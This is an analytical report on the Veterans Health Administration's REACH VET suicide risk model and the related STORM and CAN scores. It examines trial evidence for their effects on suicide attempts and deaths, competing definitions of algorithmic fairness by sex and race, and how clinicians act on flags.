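Most patients enter the REACH VET list during an unusually bad few months. The model's inputs include past suicide attempts and recent use of care, so a patient tends to rise into the top 0.1% of predicted risk after several bad events close together. Six months later, the average patient is closer to his or her usual state regardless of what clinicians have done, an effect called regression to the mean.

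To measure how much admissions fell without the programme, McCarthy and colleagues ran the REACH VET model on records from March 2014 to December 2015 and found 36,604 patients who would have been on the list had it existed. Those patients averaged 0.72 fewer mental health admissions in the six months after entering the top tier than in the six months before. The 40,816 patients who entered between March 2017 and December 2018, when the programme was running, averaged 0.77 fewer. In a simple before-and-after study, the whole 0.77 would have looked like the effect of REACH VET, although a drop more than nine-tenths as large had occurred without it.

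Subtracting the earlier cohort's change accounts for regression to the mean, but not for the changes in VHA between 2014 and 2018. The researchers therefore added patients from both periods who ranked just below the threshold, between the top 0.1% and the top 0.3%. These patients were not flagged but experienced the same changes in VHA. The four groups included 173,313 people in total.

The method is called *triple differences* because it subtracts three times. For each group, the researchers took the outcome in the six months after entry minus the outcome in the six months before. They then subtracted the change just below the threshold from the change in the top tier. Finally, they subtracted the 2014–15 result from the 2017–18 result. For the share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt, the unadjusted figures in percentage points are:

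| | 2017–18, with the programme | 2014–15, before it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in the top 0.1% | −10 | −7 |
| Change between the top 0.1% and 0.3% | −4 | −3 |
| Difference | −6 | −4 |

The triple difference is −6 − (−4), or −2 points. The top tier normally improves by 4 points more than the tier below it, but it improved by 6 points more in the REACH VET period. The extra 2 points are the programme's estimated effect, assuming the gap would otherwise have stayed at 4.

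McCarthy and colleagues included every patient in the top tier, whether or not a clinician had reached them. This avoids comparing only the patients who were easiest to contact, but the average also includes the programme's first months, when clinicians tried to reach fewer than half of those on the list.

### What changed after a REACH VET flag

For deaths and new safety plans, the researchers left out the first subtraction and used a difference in differences, comparing the gap between tiers in one period with the gap in the other. They did this because no patient could have died in the six months before entering the study, and the analysis of new safety plans covered only patients who had gone two years without one.

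| Outcome over six months | Unadjusted effect (95% interval) | Adjusted for age and sex (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed outpatient appointments per patient | +0.39 (0.09 to 0.70) | +0.31 (0.06 to 0.55) |
| Mental health admissions per patient | −0.06 (−0.08 to −0.05) | −0.08 (−0.10 to −0.05) |
| Emergency department visit days per patient | −0.05 (−0.09 to −0.01) | −0.03 (−0.06 to −0.01) |
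| New safety plan, percentage points | +3.6 (2.7 to 4.6) | +7.7 (5.6 to 9.7) |
| Any recorded suicide attempt, percentage points | −2 (−3 to −2) | −5 (−6 to −3) |
| Death by suicide, percentage points | +0.05 (−0.04 to 0.15) | +0.07 (−0.06 to 0.19) |
| Death from any cause, percentage points | −0.05 (−0.37 to 0.26) | +0.01 (−0.01 to 0.02) |

An extra 0.31 appointments per patient is about one more completed visit for every three people on the list. Patients also missed a smaller share of their appointments, by about one percentage point. The number of outpatient mental health visits did not clearly change, but McCarthy and colleagues suggest this may hide a shift from episodic to regular visits.

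The results for appointments are the most secure. A difference in differences is trustworthy only if the two groups were moving in parallel beforehand. McCarthy and colleagues checked this over the four six-month periods before patients entered the study, and the assumption failed for every outcome except appointments. They took this as a reason to use triple differences, which is sensible because the third subtraction removes any divergence that recurs in both periods. But when they repeated the check on the triple differences, significant trends remained for every outcome except appointments. They describe these trends as close to zero, which is only partly reassuring for the result on attempts because an effect of two percentage points is also close to zero.

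### How large was the fall in attempts?

The National Institute of Mental Health's *Study Shows REACH VET Program Effective for Veterans at High Risk* reports "a 5% reduction in documented suicide attempts". The published estimate is a difference between proportions, so this means five percentage points, though most readers would take it to mean that one attempt in 20 did not happen. If 20 in 100 flagged patients would otherwise have had a recorded attempt, a fall of five points leaves 15, while a fall of 5% leaves 19.

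Five points is a remarkably large effect for a chart review and a phone call, and it is more than twice the unadjusted figure. The researchers adjusted only for age and sex, which should hardly matter, because the groups were similar in both and neither differs between a patient's "before" and "after". The top tier's fall in attempts grew by about 3 points, from 7 in 2014–15 to 10 in 2017–18. If the programme caused 5 points of the 2017–18 fall, attempts would have fallen by only about 5 points without it, less than in 2014–15, even though patients just below the threshold improved slightly more in 2017–18 than in 2014–15.

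Safety plans show the same problem. The share of top-tier patients with a new plan rose by 4 points between the periods, yet the adjusted effect is 7.7 points. For deaths from any cause, adjustment narrowed the confidence interval to about a twentieth of its width, which adjusting for age and sex could not do in a cohort of this size. The most likely explanation is the step that converts the statistical model's output back to percentage points, because its result depends on the patient age and sex used in the calculation. Using a very young patient, for example, would inflate the effect on attempts and shrink the effect on deaths from illness.

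The unadjusted estimate of 2 percentage points is therefore safer to rely on. Even that would mean about 800 fewer patients with a recorded attempt among the 40,816.

Even this may be too high. Between the two periods, the fall in attempts grew by about a third among patients just below the threshold, from 3 points to 4. Had the top tier's fall grown in the same proportion, from 7 points to about 9.3, the triple difference would have been −1.3 points with no programme. The published figures are rounded to whole points, so this is a rough check, but it suggests that a general change in VHA could account for much of the effect. McCarthy and colleagues point to a bias in the other direction. Clinicians who pay closer attention to flagged patients will probably record more of those patients' attempts, which would hide part of a true reduction. Both biases are plausible, and the data don't show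 which is larger.

### Deaths after a REACH VET flag

The evaluation had cause-of-death data for 30,288 flagged patients, of whom 84 died by suicide within six months. The adjusted interval for the program's effect runs from 0.06 percentage points fewer suicides to 0.19 more. Among those patients, that would mean anything from 18 suicides prevented to about 58 added. At the favourable end, REACH VET would have cut suicides in the flagged group by about 18%. The result rules out a dramatic benefit but is consistent with a useful one, and with harm. The researchers calculated that they would have needed at least 430,598 observations to detect a 10% reduction, but they had 152,515.

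Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, extended the work to patients flagged up to June 2021 and followed them for as long as two years. They compared suicide rates in the top tier with those just below the threshold, before and during the programme:

| Follow-up | Top tier's rate relative to the tier below, 2014–15 | Same ratio, 2017–21 | Change attributed to REACH VET (95% interval) |
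| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 1.40 | 1.65 | 1.18 (0.83 to 1.69) |
| 12 months | 1.34 | 1.68 | 1.25 (0.94 to 1.67) |
| 24 months | 1.58 | 1.46 | 0.92 (0.68 to 1.24) |

The last column is the later ratio divided by the earlier one, so a figure below 1 would favour the programme. None of the three differs clearly from 1. The 12-month interval is consistent with a reduction of at most 6%, but the 24-month interval is consistent with one of up to 32%, so it would be a mistake to rely on either one. Dent and colleagues also found no effect on deaths from external causes or from all causes.

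Collecting more data with the same design will not answer this question soon. Dent and colleagues estimate that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference in suicide risk over 12 months. In 2017 and 2018, about 49,000 patients a year entered the two groups they compare. At that rate, VHA would need more than 25 years to reach 1.4 million.

Deaths did not fall under REACH VET, although attempts appeared to. Dent and colleagues point out that people who die by suicide tend to be older, more often male and in worse physical health than people who survive an attempt, so the programme may help those who survive more. The fall in attempts may also be smaller than the published figure, as the unadjusted result suggests, and a small effect on deaths could not be detected in these data. Other programmes also complicate the comparison. In late 2018 VA began requiring safety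 planning for at-risk patients in its emergency departments, as described by Dams, Kinnard and colleagues (2025) in *Is the Veterans Affairs Suicide Prevention in Emergency Department Intervention associated with*. Patients just below the REACH VET threshold could receive that help too, which would reduce the measured difference between the tiers.

A randomised trial would avoid most of these problems, but VHA launched REACH VET at all its facilities at about the same time, which left no comparison group. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial to evaluate implementation* (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of a suicide risk model in behavioural health clinics at three large health systems outside VHA. The clinics start using the model in three randomly ordered waves. The trial registration reproduced by Syfrah (2023) lists January 2026 as the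 completion date for the main data collection. The trial is designed to measure suicide attempts, which are common enough for a trial of this kind.

### The STORM trial

VHA randomised the rollout of STORM's case reviews in a *stepped-wedge* trial, in which every site starts without the new policy and switches to it at a random time. Researchers can then compare sites that have switched with sites that have not, and each site's results with its own earlier ones. The design suits a health system that intends to introduce a policy everywhere but can't do so all at once.

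In April 2018, all 140 VHA medical centres required reviews only for patients whose predicted risk of an overdose or suicide-related event was above 16.56%, the top 1%. Half of the centres, chosen at random, lowered the threshold to 6.09%, the top 5%, in February 2019. The others followed in August. Strombotne and colleagues studied 44,042 patients between the two thresholds, for whom the change meant a "very high" risk label on the dashboard and a mandatory team review. They counted 32,197 patients as controls and 11,845 as treated, and followed each for up to 127 days.

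The mandate had no detectable effect on the main outcome, which was any of nine serious adverse events, including overdoses, falls, accidents and suicide-related events. The adjusted odds were 0.995 times those of the controls, with an interval from 0.88 to 1.13. But the adjusted odds of death from any cause were 0.78 times those of the controls, with an interval from 0.65 to 0.94. Strombotne and colleagues conclude that the programme substantially reduced mortality, and liken the size of the effect to that of common heart medications.

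Strombotne and colleagues report that they added mortality as an outcome after the trial had begun, and they label it exploratory. The trial's public registration, ISRCTN's *Evaluation of a Veterans Health Administration tool and policy* (2017), lists adverse events as the primary outcome, and case reviews and protective measures as secondary ones. The researchers had a good reason to add mortality. VHA records nearly all deaths, but it records an overdose or a fall only if the patient comes in for care, and a review may make staff more likely to notice such events. Still, they tested 11 patient outcomes, and only mortality showed a clear effect. The interval implies that a result this strong would occur by chance about once in 150 tests. With 11 tests, the chance of at least one such result is roughly 7%, if one treats them as independent.

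### Can the fall in deaths be right?

The raw death rates were 6.7% among controls and 6.9% among treated patients. The benefit appears only after adjusting for month, medical centre and patient characteristics.

Some adjustment is essential in a stepped-wedge trial because treated patients come mostly from later months, so the effects of other changes over time can be mistaken for effects of the policy. The researchers also stopped following control patients when their centre switched, which gave some of them less time in which to die and so lowered the controls' raw death rate. Treated patients were also slightly more likely to have metastatic cancer (7.0%, against 6.1% of controls).

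But these results depend heavily on the statistical model, because adjustment changed them so much. If the odds ratio of 0.78 is right, about 8.7% of the treated patients would have died without the mandate, compared with the 6.9% who did die. Yet their average predicted risk was almost identical to the controls', and most other illnesses were about equally common in both groups. Adjustment changed the result for suicide-related events even more, from 39% higher odds among treated patients to 41% lower odds, although the adjusted interval includes no effect.

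The size of the effect is also hard to explain given how few patients got a review. About 30% of treated patients had one, compared with 4% of controls. If the additional reviews accounted for the whole benefit, they would have had to prevent roughly four in five of the deaths otherwise expected among the patients who received them. That isn't credible for deaths from all causes in a group with an average age of 58 and much heart disease and cancer. The "very high" label might have changed care even where nobody documented a review, and treated patients received an average of half an additional protective measure each, such as naloxone or a timely drug screen. This makes some benefit plausible, but a 22% reduction in the odds of death seems too large.

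A second random assignment in the same 140 centres gives a little more evidence. Half received a version of the policy that threatened extra oversight if they completed too few reviews. Minegishi, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Policy Evaluation of the Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool*, found no relationship between this wording and adverse events or deaths. Patients at the centres without the threat were more likely to get a review. If reviews prevented as many deaths as the main trial suggests, those centres might have had fewer deaths, though a small difference in review rates would not be enough to produce a detectable effect.

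### Patients with opioid use disorder

The most worrying result concerns patients newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder during the trial. *Effect of a Veterans Health Administration mandate to case review patients* (Auty, Barr and Frakt, 2023) compared those whose medical centre had already lowered the threshold (the treated group) with those whose centre had not. Of the 28,251 patients, 8,930 were in the treated group, and 1.4% of the whole sample died within 90 days of diagnosis. The adjusted odds of death were 1.74 times as high in the treated group (interval 1.06 to 2.87). Among patients who had an opioid prescription before the diagnosis but not after it, the odds were 5.87 times as high, with a very wide interval (1.85 to 18.58).

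In *Case Review was Associated with Increased Mortality Among Patients Prescribed Opioids*, the physician Darius Rastegar suggests two possible reasons for the higher mortality. Clinicians may have stopped or reduced opioids too quickly, and medical centres may have had too little support to offer people with a new diagnosis. Both are plausible. A review team that sees a "very high" risk label may decide that ending the prescription is safest, and a patient with opioid use disorder who loses a prescribed supply may turn to a more dangerous one.

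This analysis could be biased. The trial randomised medical centres, but patients entered this group only when a clinician diagnosed them, and the mandate could have changed who got a diagnosis. If reviews uncovered the disorder in sicker patients, the treated group would have had more deaths even if the reviews harmed no one. The figure of 5.87 is even less reliable, because the researchers chose that subgroup after the fact, and patients who died soon after diagnosis had little time to receive another prescription.

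Accepting the 0.78 while dismissing the 1.74 would be inconsistent, since both come from secondary analyses of the same trial. Both could also be partly right, because a policy can help most flagged patients and harm a minority. The practical step for VHA is to track whether clinicians stop opioids after a review and what happens to those patients next, separately for people with opioid use disorder.

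## What makes a risk model fair

A model that ranks patients well on average can still work less well for one group than another. Women are a small minority of VHA patients, so the suicide model could be badly wrong about their risk with little effect on its overall accuracy. In 2024 journalists reported that the model favoured white men, and researchers have found racial differences in the CAN score and STORM. These findings use different definitions of fairness, and a model can meet one without meeting another.

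### Four definitions

- *Leaving out protected traits*: the model has no input for race, sex or any other trait that law or policy protects.
- *Equal false negative rates*: among patients who have the outcome, the model misses the same share in every group.
- *Equal calibration*: patients with the same score have the outcome at the same rate, whichever group they belong to.
- *Equal recording*: the data capture the outcome equally well in every group. Researchers call a failure of this kind label bias.

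In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 1,000 patients. Every patient's true risk is either 20% or 2.5%, the model estimates each risk correctly, and VHA flags everyone whose risk is 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients at 20% risk (flagged) | 200 | 40 |
| Patients at 2.5% risk (not flagged) | 800 | 960 |
| Outcomes among flagged patients | 40 | 8 |
| Outcomes among the rest | 20 | 24 |
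| False negative rate | 20 of 60 (33%) | 24 of 32 (75%) |

The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups, but it misses a third of the outcomes in group A and three-quarters of those in group B. Its risk estimates are correct for everyone in group B, but it misses a larger share of outcomes there because the group has fewer high-risk patients. Most of the group's outcomes therefore occur among its many low-risk patients.

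Write v for the positive predictive value, f for the share of a group that VHA flags and b for the group's outcome rate. Then:

sensitivity = v × f / b

In both groups, 20% of flagged patients have the outcome. VHA flags 20% of group A, whose outcome rate is 6%, and 4% of group B, whose outcome rate is 3.2%. Because flagged patients are equally likely to have the outcome in either group, the false negative rates can match only if the ratio of the share flagged to the outcome rate is the same in both groups.

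VHA could make the false negative rates match by lowering the threshold for group B. If it still had staff for only 240 reviews, it would have to flag about 99 patients in group A and 141 in group B. The false negative rate would then be 67% in both groups. But the list would include about 30 of the patients who go on to have the outcome instead of 48, because about 100 people at 2.5% risk would have replaced 100 people at 20% risk.

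In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) found the same conflict in lung cancer screening. If doctors screen everyone whose predicted risk is above 2%, the false negative rate is 10% for Black patients, 13% for white patients, 28% for Asian patients and 44% for Hispanic patients. Bringing all four rates to about 15% would mean screening Hispanic patients above 1.1% and Black patients above 2.3%. Coots and colleagues object that this would harm members of every group, because people below 2% can expect more harm than good from screening.

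That objection is weaker for REACH VET, although missed outcomes are still a drawback. REACH VET's threshold reflects how many charts staff can review, so a patient just below it might benefit from a review about as much as one just above.

Leaving out a protected trait can conflict with equal calibration. Suppose patients in two groups have identical records, but 8% of the first group and 4% of the second will have the outcome, for reasons the records don't include. If the groups are the same size, a model with no input for group gives everyone a risk of 6%, which is too low for the first group and too high for the second. A model can give each group the right risk only if it has an input for group or for whatever causes the difference.

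Unequal recording of outcomes is the hardest failure to detect. Suppose VHA recorded only half of group B's outcomes. The group's flagged patients would appear to have an outcome rate of 10%, and an auditor would conclude that the model overestimates their risk even though it is exactly right. The measured false negative rate would stay at 75%, because the missing records would halve both the recorded outcomes among unflagged patients and the recorded total.

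Coots and colleagues describe a commercial algorithm that used predicted costs as a stand-in for patients' need for care. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs, so the algorithm passed the calibration test. But at the cutoff for extra care, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients, because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients.

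### Women and the 2017 suicide model

The Fuller Project, a non-profit newsroom that covers women's issues, reported in its 2024 investigation *Artificial Intelligence* that the REACH VET model's 61 variables included "divorced and male" and "widowed and male" but no such variable for any group of women. Being a white man also raised a patient's score. The model had no variable for intimate partner violence or for military sexual trauma, which means sexual assault or harassment during service. About one in three women and one in 50 men tell their VA providers they have experienced military sexual trauma.

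Matthew Miller, VA's executive director for suicide prevention, told The Fuller Project that VA had considered military sexual trauma along with hundreds of other variables, but left it out because others were stronger predictors of suicide. He also said that divorce and the death of a spouse predicted suicide in men but not in women. In Nextgov/FCW's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (2024), a VA official confirmed that being male has a positive weight in the model but denied that the model prioritises men, saying it prioritises only the people at highest risk.

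The model's terms for men are easier to defend than its lack of terms for women. If divorce raises men's risk but not women's, a single weight for divorce would be too low for men and too high for women, so separate weights improve calibration for both. Men also have a higher suicide rate, and a model that didn't account for this would underestimate their risk. The critics also wanted VA to consider sex. Joy Ilem of Disabled American Veterans, a veterans' organisation, wanted the model to include more factors specific to women, such as pregnancy and menopause.

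VA's reply about trauma concerns prediction across all patients, and most VHA patients who die by suicide are men. A factor that separated high-risk from low-risk women very well would improve the fit for only a small share of the deaths, so penalised regression could drop it and keep one that was mildly useful for men. Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute (2021) quotes its researcher Yates Coley making a similar point about race, that current methods are designed to maximise accuracy across everyone and so work best for the largest group. VA's model could therefore be poor for women even if VA is right about predictive power across all patients.

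Naomi Mathis, also of Disabled American Veterans, told Nextgov/FCW that veterans under-report military sexual trauma, which would make it look less important than it is. According to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk*, anonymous surveys suggest that more than two in three women veterans may have experienced it. Suppose exactly two in three had, half of them told a provider, and survivors had twice the suicide rate of other women. Half of the women whose records showed no trauma would then be survivors, so that group's average rate would be 1.5 times that of women without trauma. The rate among women with recorded trauma would be only a third higher than that group's (2 ÷ 1.5), even though survivors had twice the rate of other women.

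This argument explains why VA found a weak effect, but it does not show that adding the variable would help much, because the model can use only what is in the record. Mathis answers that leaving the variable out ignores the survivors who do report. *Predictors of non‐fatal suicide attempts among Veterans Health Administration* (2024) counts 212,215 VHA patients with a positive screen for military sexual trauma, and treats such trauma as an established risk factor for suicidal behaviour.

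The model may still find these patients through other variables, such as past suicide attempts or psychiatric diagnoses. It did so for veterans involved with the courts, jails or prisons. Harris and colleagues note that the model had no input for legal involvement, yet these veterans made up 0.8% of VHA patients and 11.8% of those flagged. *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* reports that refitting the model on legally involved veterans alone cut the false negative rate for attempts and deaths from 55.1% to 52.7%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Adding four predictors that staff thought important for this group, including family discord and severe pain, made the predictions slightly worse.

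This supports VA's view that a missing variable need not mean a neglected group. The evidence is indirect, though, because women's records may show different patterns. *Mental health care may not keep pace with needs of women veterans* (Schoenherr, 2026) describes a survey of veterans who served after September 2001. Women reported substantially more mental health and substance use problems than men, but did not have correspondingly more mental health appointments. The REACH VET model relies partly on use of care, so it could underestimate the risk of women whose distress has not led to treatment.

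Women's share of the list can't settle the dispute, because men have a higher suicide rate and a fair list should therefore contain a smaller share of women than the patient population does. Women were 7% of the 173,313 people in McCarthy and colleagues' evaluation, which covered flagged patients and those just below the threshold. The Fuller Project's count of over 800,000 women using VA services in 2024 would make them between 9% and 13% of patients, depending on whether the denominator is the 9 million people VHA serves or the 6.3 million it scores. The better comparison is with women's share of suicides among VHA patients. National totals are a poor substitute because they include many veterans who were not in VHA care, as does the 2024 total of 6,488 that Slayton (2026) reports in *Suicide rate among military veterans sees little change, VA data shows*.

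False negative rates by sex would be more informative, but estimating them takes a lot of data. At the model's overall sensitivity of 1.9%, it would have flagged about two of every 100 women who died by suicide, so in a group that size, flagging one more or one fewer would change the sensitivity by half. Counting suicide attempts as well would give steadier figures, provided that VHA records men's and women's attempts equally well.

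A calibration check would use every death, whether or not VHA had flagged the patient. VA could add up the predicted risks of all women with a recorded history of military sexual trauma and compare the total with the number who died by suicide. If the two matched, the other variables would already account for the trauma, as VA replied. If the model predicted 100 deaths and 150 occurred, the critics would be right. The same check for all women would show whether the 2017 weights still predicted their risk accurately after 2021, when the suicide rate rose by 24.1% among women veterans and 6.3% among men.

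VA told Nextgov/FCW that it had tested whether the model estimated risk fairly across demographic groups, but gave no results. It also declined to give The Fuller Project data on the veterans the model had flagged. Meredith Broussard, a researcher at New York University, argued that when people defend an algorithm that favours the majority as "just math", systemic bias is the likely explanation. Her argument is a good reason to test the model, but it does not establish what the result would be. The investigation established what was in the model, but neither it nor VA has shown how much the omissions harmed women.

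### Black veterans and the CAN score

The CAN score has never used race, so it meets the definition of fairness that REACH VET did not. Parikh, Linn and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Racial Equity in the Veterans Health Administration*, tested whether it was fair in another sense. They took the last CAN score of 2016 for 791,438 Black and 3,540,877 white veterans in primary care and checked who died in 2017. They treated a score at or above the 80th percentile as a prediction of death. The false negative rate, the share of deaths that the score missed, was 35.3% for Black veterans and 26.5% for white veterans.

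Parikh and colleagues conclude that the score underestimates Black veterans' risk of death. They attribute this to Black veterans being younger than white veterans (median age 59 versus 67) but having much the same illnesses. List, Palevsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*, explain why this could mislead the model. Age is the most influential variable in the one-year mortality score, and Black veterans die younger on average. If the model learns from a mostly white population that people in their fifties rarely die, it may underestimate a Black veteran's risk at that age.

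The mechanism is plausible, but the matched comparisons are evidence against it. When the researchers compared Black and white veterans with the same illnesses, 2.1% of the Black veterans and 3.6% of the white veterans died, because the Black veterans were younger. When they matched on age as well, the rates were 2.9% and 3.0%. The University of Pennsylvania's *Ameliorating Racial Unfairness in a VA Algorithm for High-Risk Veterans* reports that the CAN scores of these age-matched groups were also equivalent. Similar scores and similar death rates are what one would expect from a score that is equally calibrated for both groups.

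A gap in false negative rates can arise even when the model doesn't underestimate risk, as it did for groups A and B. Black veterans had lower scores on average (41.8, against 52.2 for white veterans), so a smaller share of them reached the 80th percentile, and a larger share of their deaths occurred below it. Matching covers only veterans with a counterpart in the other group, so the model could still underestimate risk for the rest, though the published figures don't show that it does.

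The attempts at correction fit this reading. Parikh and colleagues retrained the model with extra weight on Black veterans, and the false negative rates barely changed, to 34.1% and 25.4%. The Pennsylvania team also tried interactions and separate models by race, but neither closed the gap. If the wrong weight for age were the main cause, a model fitted only to Black veterans should have closed it.

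The gap still matters if a programme uses the score to offer extra care, because Black veterans who are about to die are more likely to miss that offer, even if every score is right. The researchers want data on social conditions, which might help the model pick out the younger patients in real danger. VHA could also lower the threshold for younger patients, but it would then have to review more people at lower risk.

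Another option is to rank patients by the years of life that care might save, which would favour the young. But Coots and colleagues point out that Black Americans have a lower life expectancy, partly because of income and where they live, so a model that predicted years of life could give them lower priority.

VHA's mortality figures are consistent with Black patients being a younger, sicker group. *Racial/Ethnic Disparities in Mortality Across the Veterans Health Administration* (Wong, Hoggatt et al., 2019) found higher mortality among Black men than white men in VHA, though the gap was smaller than in the general population. Because the gap in deaths nearly disappears among veterans matched on age and illness, much of the excess probably comes through illnesses that the CAN score already counts.

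### The same STORM score, different outcomes

*Differences in adverse outcomes across race and ethnicity among Veterans*, a 2023 study, tested STORM more directly by comparing the outcomes of patients of different races who had similar scores. It followed 84,473 patients whose predicted risk was between 4.20% and 6.09%. The upper limit was the threshold for the top 5%, and the researchers left out patients above it because a case review might have changed their outcomes.

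Over the next six months, Black patients were less likely than white patients with similar scores to have a recorded overdose or suicide-related event. Black, Hispanic and Asian patients were also less likely to die. The Incidental Economist's *VHA's Risk Prediction Model*, an account from the VHA research centre behind the study, reports that the differences remained after adjustment for age, sex and medical centre. But among patients under 65, only Hispanic patients had clearly lower odds of death than white patients.

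STORM, like CAN, has no input for race. It is not equally calibrated in this band, where it overestimates the risk of Black patients relative to white patients. Parikh and colleagues suspected that CAN errs in the opposite direction.

VHA records overdoses and suicide-related events only if it learns of them, so unequal recording could produce a false result of this kind. The Incidental Economist points out that white veterans are more likely to seek care outside VHA, so VHA is probably missing more of their events, and the true difference may be larger. Unequal recording is less of a problem for deaths.

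List and colleagues describe an earlier audit of STORM that also found racial differences. A VA evaluation centre began developing the audit framework in 2019 and tried it on data from 2014 for 4,214,579 patients. The numbers of false negatives and false positives for each correct flag differed by race. However, the data lacked some of the variables in the working version of STORM, and groups such as American Indian and Asian veterans were too small for clear results. The centre planned to repeat the audit on 2018 and 2019 outcomes and to explore race-specific models or thresholds, which could improve calibration but would require VHA to use race.

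An overestimate of risk can help or hurt Black patients, depending on what happens after a patient is flagged. If a case review brings naloxone and a better pain plan, white patients with the same score are disadvantaged because their greater need doesn't give them higher priority. If the review leads clinicians to stop opioids too quickly, Black patients face more of that danger than their risk justifies. The STORM trial found evidence for both possibilities, since there were fewer deaths overall but more among patients newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder. Equal false negative rates are a sensible goal only when a flag brings help. Coots and colleagues would instead judge an algorithm by its effects on patients, which is right in principle but requires VHA to know those effects for each group.

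### Taking race out of the suicide model

In *Racial/Ethnic Disparities in the Performance of Prediction Models for Death by Suicide* (2021), Coley, Johnson and colleagues used records from seven health systems outside VHA to predict suicide within 90 days of an outpatient mental health visit. They tried logistic regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. They concluded that the models might bring fewer benefits and more harm to Black patients, American Indian and Alaska Native patients, and patients with no recorded race than to white, Hispanic and Asian patients. Coley said in Psychiatric News (*Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities*, 2021) that health systems should audit every model by race and pause before using one that fails the audit.

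REACH VET 2.0, in use since June 2025, includes military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence as variables and leaves out race and ethnicity. VA may still have been right about the trauma variables' predictive power in 2017, because the old model had only 61 variables and each had to improve prediction enough to justify including it, while the new one has 650. *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, the 2026 paper that presents the new model, reports "equitable performance across demographic groups". This could refer to ranking, calibration or false negative rates, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. To judge the claim, readers need to know which measure was used and its value for each group.

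Removing race satisfies the definition of fairness that bars protected traits, at least for race itself. But the new model also uses data about the areas where patients live, which often correlates with race, so a patient's race may still affect the score indirectly.

Removing race from a risk model is more likely to make calibration less equal across racial groups than more equal. When race is an input, logistic regression roughly matches the average predicted risk in each racial group to the recorded rate in the training data. Without race, the averages match only if the other variables explain the difference between groups. The 2017 model treated white veterans' recorded risk as higher, so if the other variables don't explain the difference, a model without race will underestimate risk for white veterans.

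Leaving race out of a risk model may do little practical harm. Coots and colleagues compared diabetes models with and without race. The model without race was badly calibrated, yet 94% of people got the same screening recommendation from both, and adding race raised the total benefit by only 0.2%. Most people whose recommendation changed were close to the threshold, where screening makes little difference. A modest weight for race in REACH VET would also mainly affect patients near the threshold, and replacing one patient on the list with another at nearly equal risk hardly changes how many deaths the list could prevent.

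Older equations for estimating kidney function included race, and many hospitals responded to criticism by dropping the adjustment. According to Coots and colleagues, the new estimates made Black patients look less healthy than they probably were. Researchers later replaced race with a blood protein, cystatin C, and got roughly calibrated estimates. Similarly, the 650 variables in REACH VET 2.0 need to supply whatever information race had carried.

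Removing a positive weight for white men gives some of their places on the list to other veterans, so the model will miss a larger share of suicides among white men and a smaller share among other veterans. This narrows the gap in false negative rates only if the 2017 model missed a larger share of other veterans' suicides. The possible gain is also small, because the list leaves out 98% of all suicides at the current threshold. Even with equal rates, the model would miss nearly all suicides among veterans of every race.

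The best argument for removing race from the 2017 model is that officials may have missed more suicides among Black veterans than among white veterans. Death certificates cover every veteran, but a death counts as a suicide only if an official classifies it as one. The review *Application of Natural Language Processing (NLP) in Detecting and Preventing Suicide Ideation* describes an analysis of death records from 37 states in which race-specific accounts of the deaths made it easier to identify suicides among Black people. This suggests that standard methods may miss some of them. If so, part of the model's weight on being white may have reflected better recording of white veterans' suicides, and removing it would correct an error. The training data would still omit the unrecorded suicides, however, so the model could still underestimate Black veterans' risk through other variables.

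The University of Pennsylvania's *Examining Racial Bias in Predictive Analytic Tools* describes a project to build a new version of the CAN score that includes race and social conditions. It can make sense to add race to CAN while removing it from a suicide model. CAN predicts death from any cause, which VHA records almost completely, so a weight for race would mostly reflect real differences in mortality. In a suicide model, that weight could also reflect how officials classify deaths.

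## How clinicians use the scores

A flag can help a patient only if somebody acts on it. *Uptake* is the share of flagged patients for whom staff complete a given step, so an uptake figure means little unless the step is clear. A clinician can acknowledge a flag without opening the patient's chart, document a review without speaking to the patient, and reach the patient without changing their care. VHA's national figures for REACH VET cover acknowledgement, review and contact, but not changes in care, which are the point of the programme.

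### One flag, step by step

When a veteran who already sees a VHA psychiatrist first enters the top 0.1% of predicted risk, the facility's REACH VET coordinator gives the task to the psychiatrist. If a veteran has no mental health provider, the coordinator gives it to the primary care provider or to mental health staff. The coordinator records the choice and the notification in a note in the veteran's record.

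The psychiatrist acknowledges the name and then re-evaluates the veteran's care. According to *REACH VET* (2018), the Department of Veterans Affairs' overview of the programme, this review should cover all of the veteran's care, not only the psychiatrist's part. The psychiatrist checks past screening results, diagnoses and treatment plans, and whether the veteran can get the services they have asked for. The psychiatrist must also consider extra help, such as a safety plan, caring messages or closer monitoring of stressful events. VHA lets clinicians decide whether to use any of these options, because there was little evidence on what helps people whose risk is mainly statistical.

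The psychiatrist then calls the veteran, discusses the flag and any further care, and asks about current symptoms and stresses. The review and the outreach are recorded in a provider note that follows a standard template.

VHA introduced the templates to cut paperwork, and they also supply the data for its completion figures. Managers can see on the dashboard which tasks staff have completed for each veteran, facility and region. But a completed template shows only that someone filled it in, since a clinician who spent two minutes on the chart can produce the same entry as one who spent an hour.

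### What the completion figures count

McCarthy gives national figures for three dates. The last row below, which is not in his slides, is the share of patients whom clinicians tried to contact multiplied by the share of those attempts that succeeded.

| | March 2017 | December 2018 | September 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinator acknowledged the flag | 87% | 98% | 100% |
| Clinician acknowledged the flag | 51% | 91% | 99% |
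| Clinician documented a care evaluation | 46% | 88% | 99% |
| Clinician attempted outreach | 43% | 86% | 99% |
| Outreach succeeded, share of attempts | 74% | 71% | 89% |
| Outreach succeeded, share of all flagged patients | 32% | 61% | 88% |

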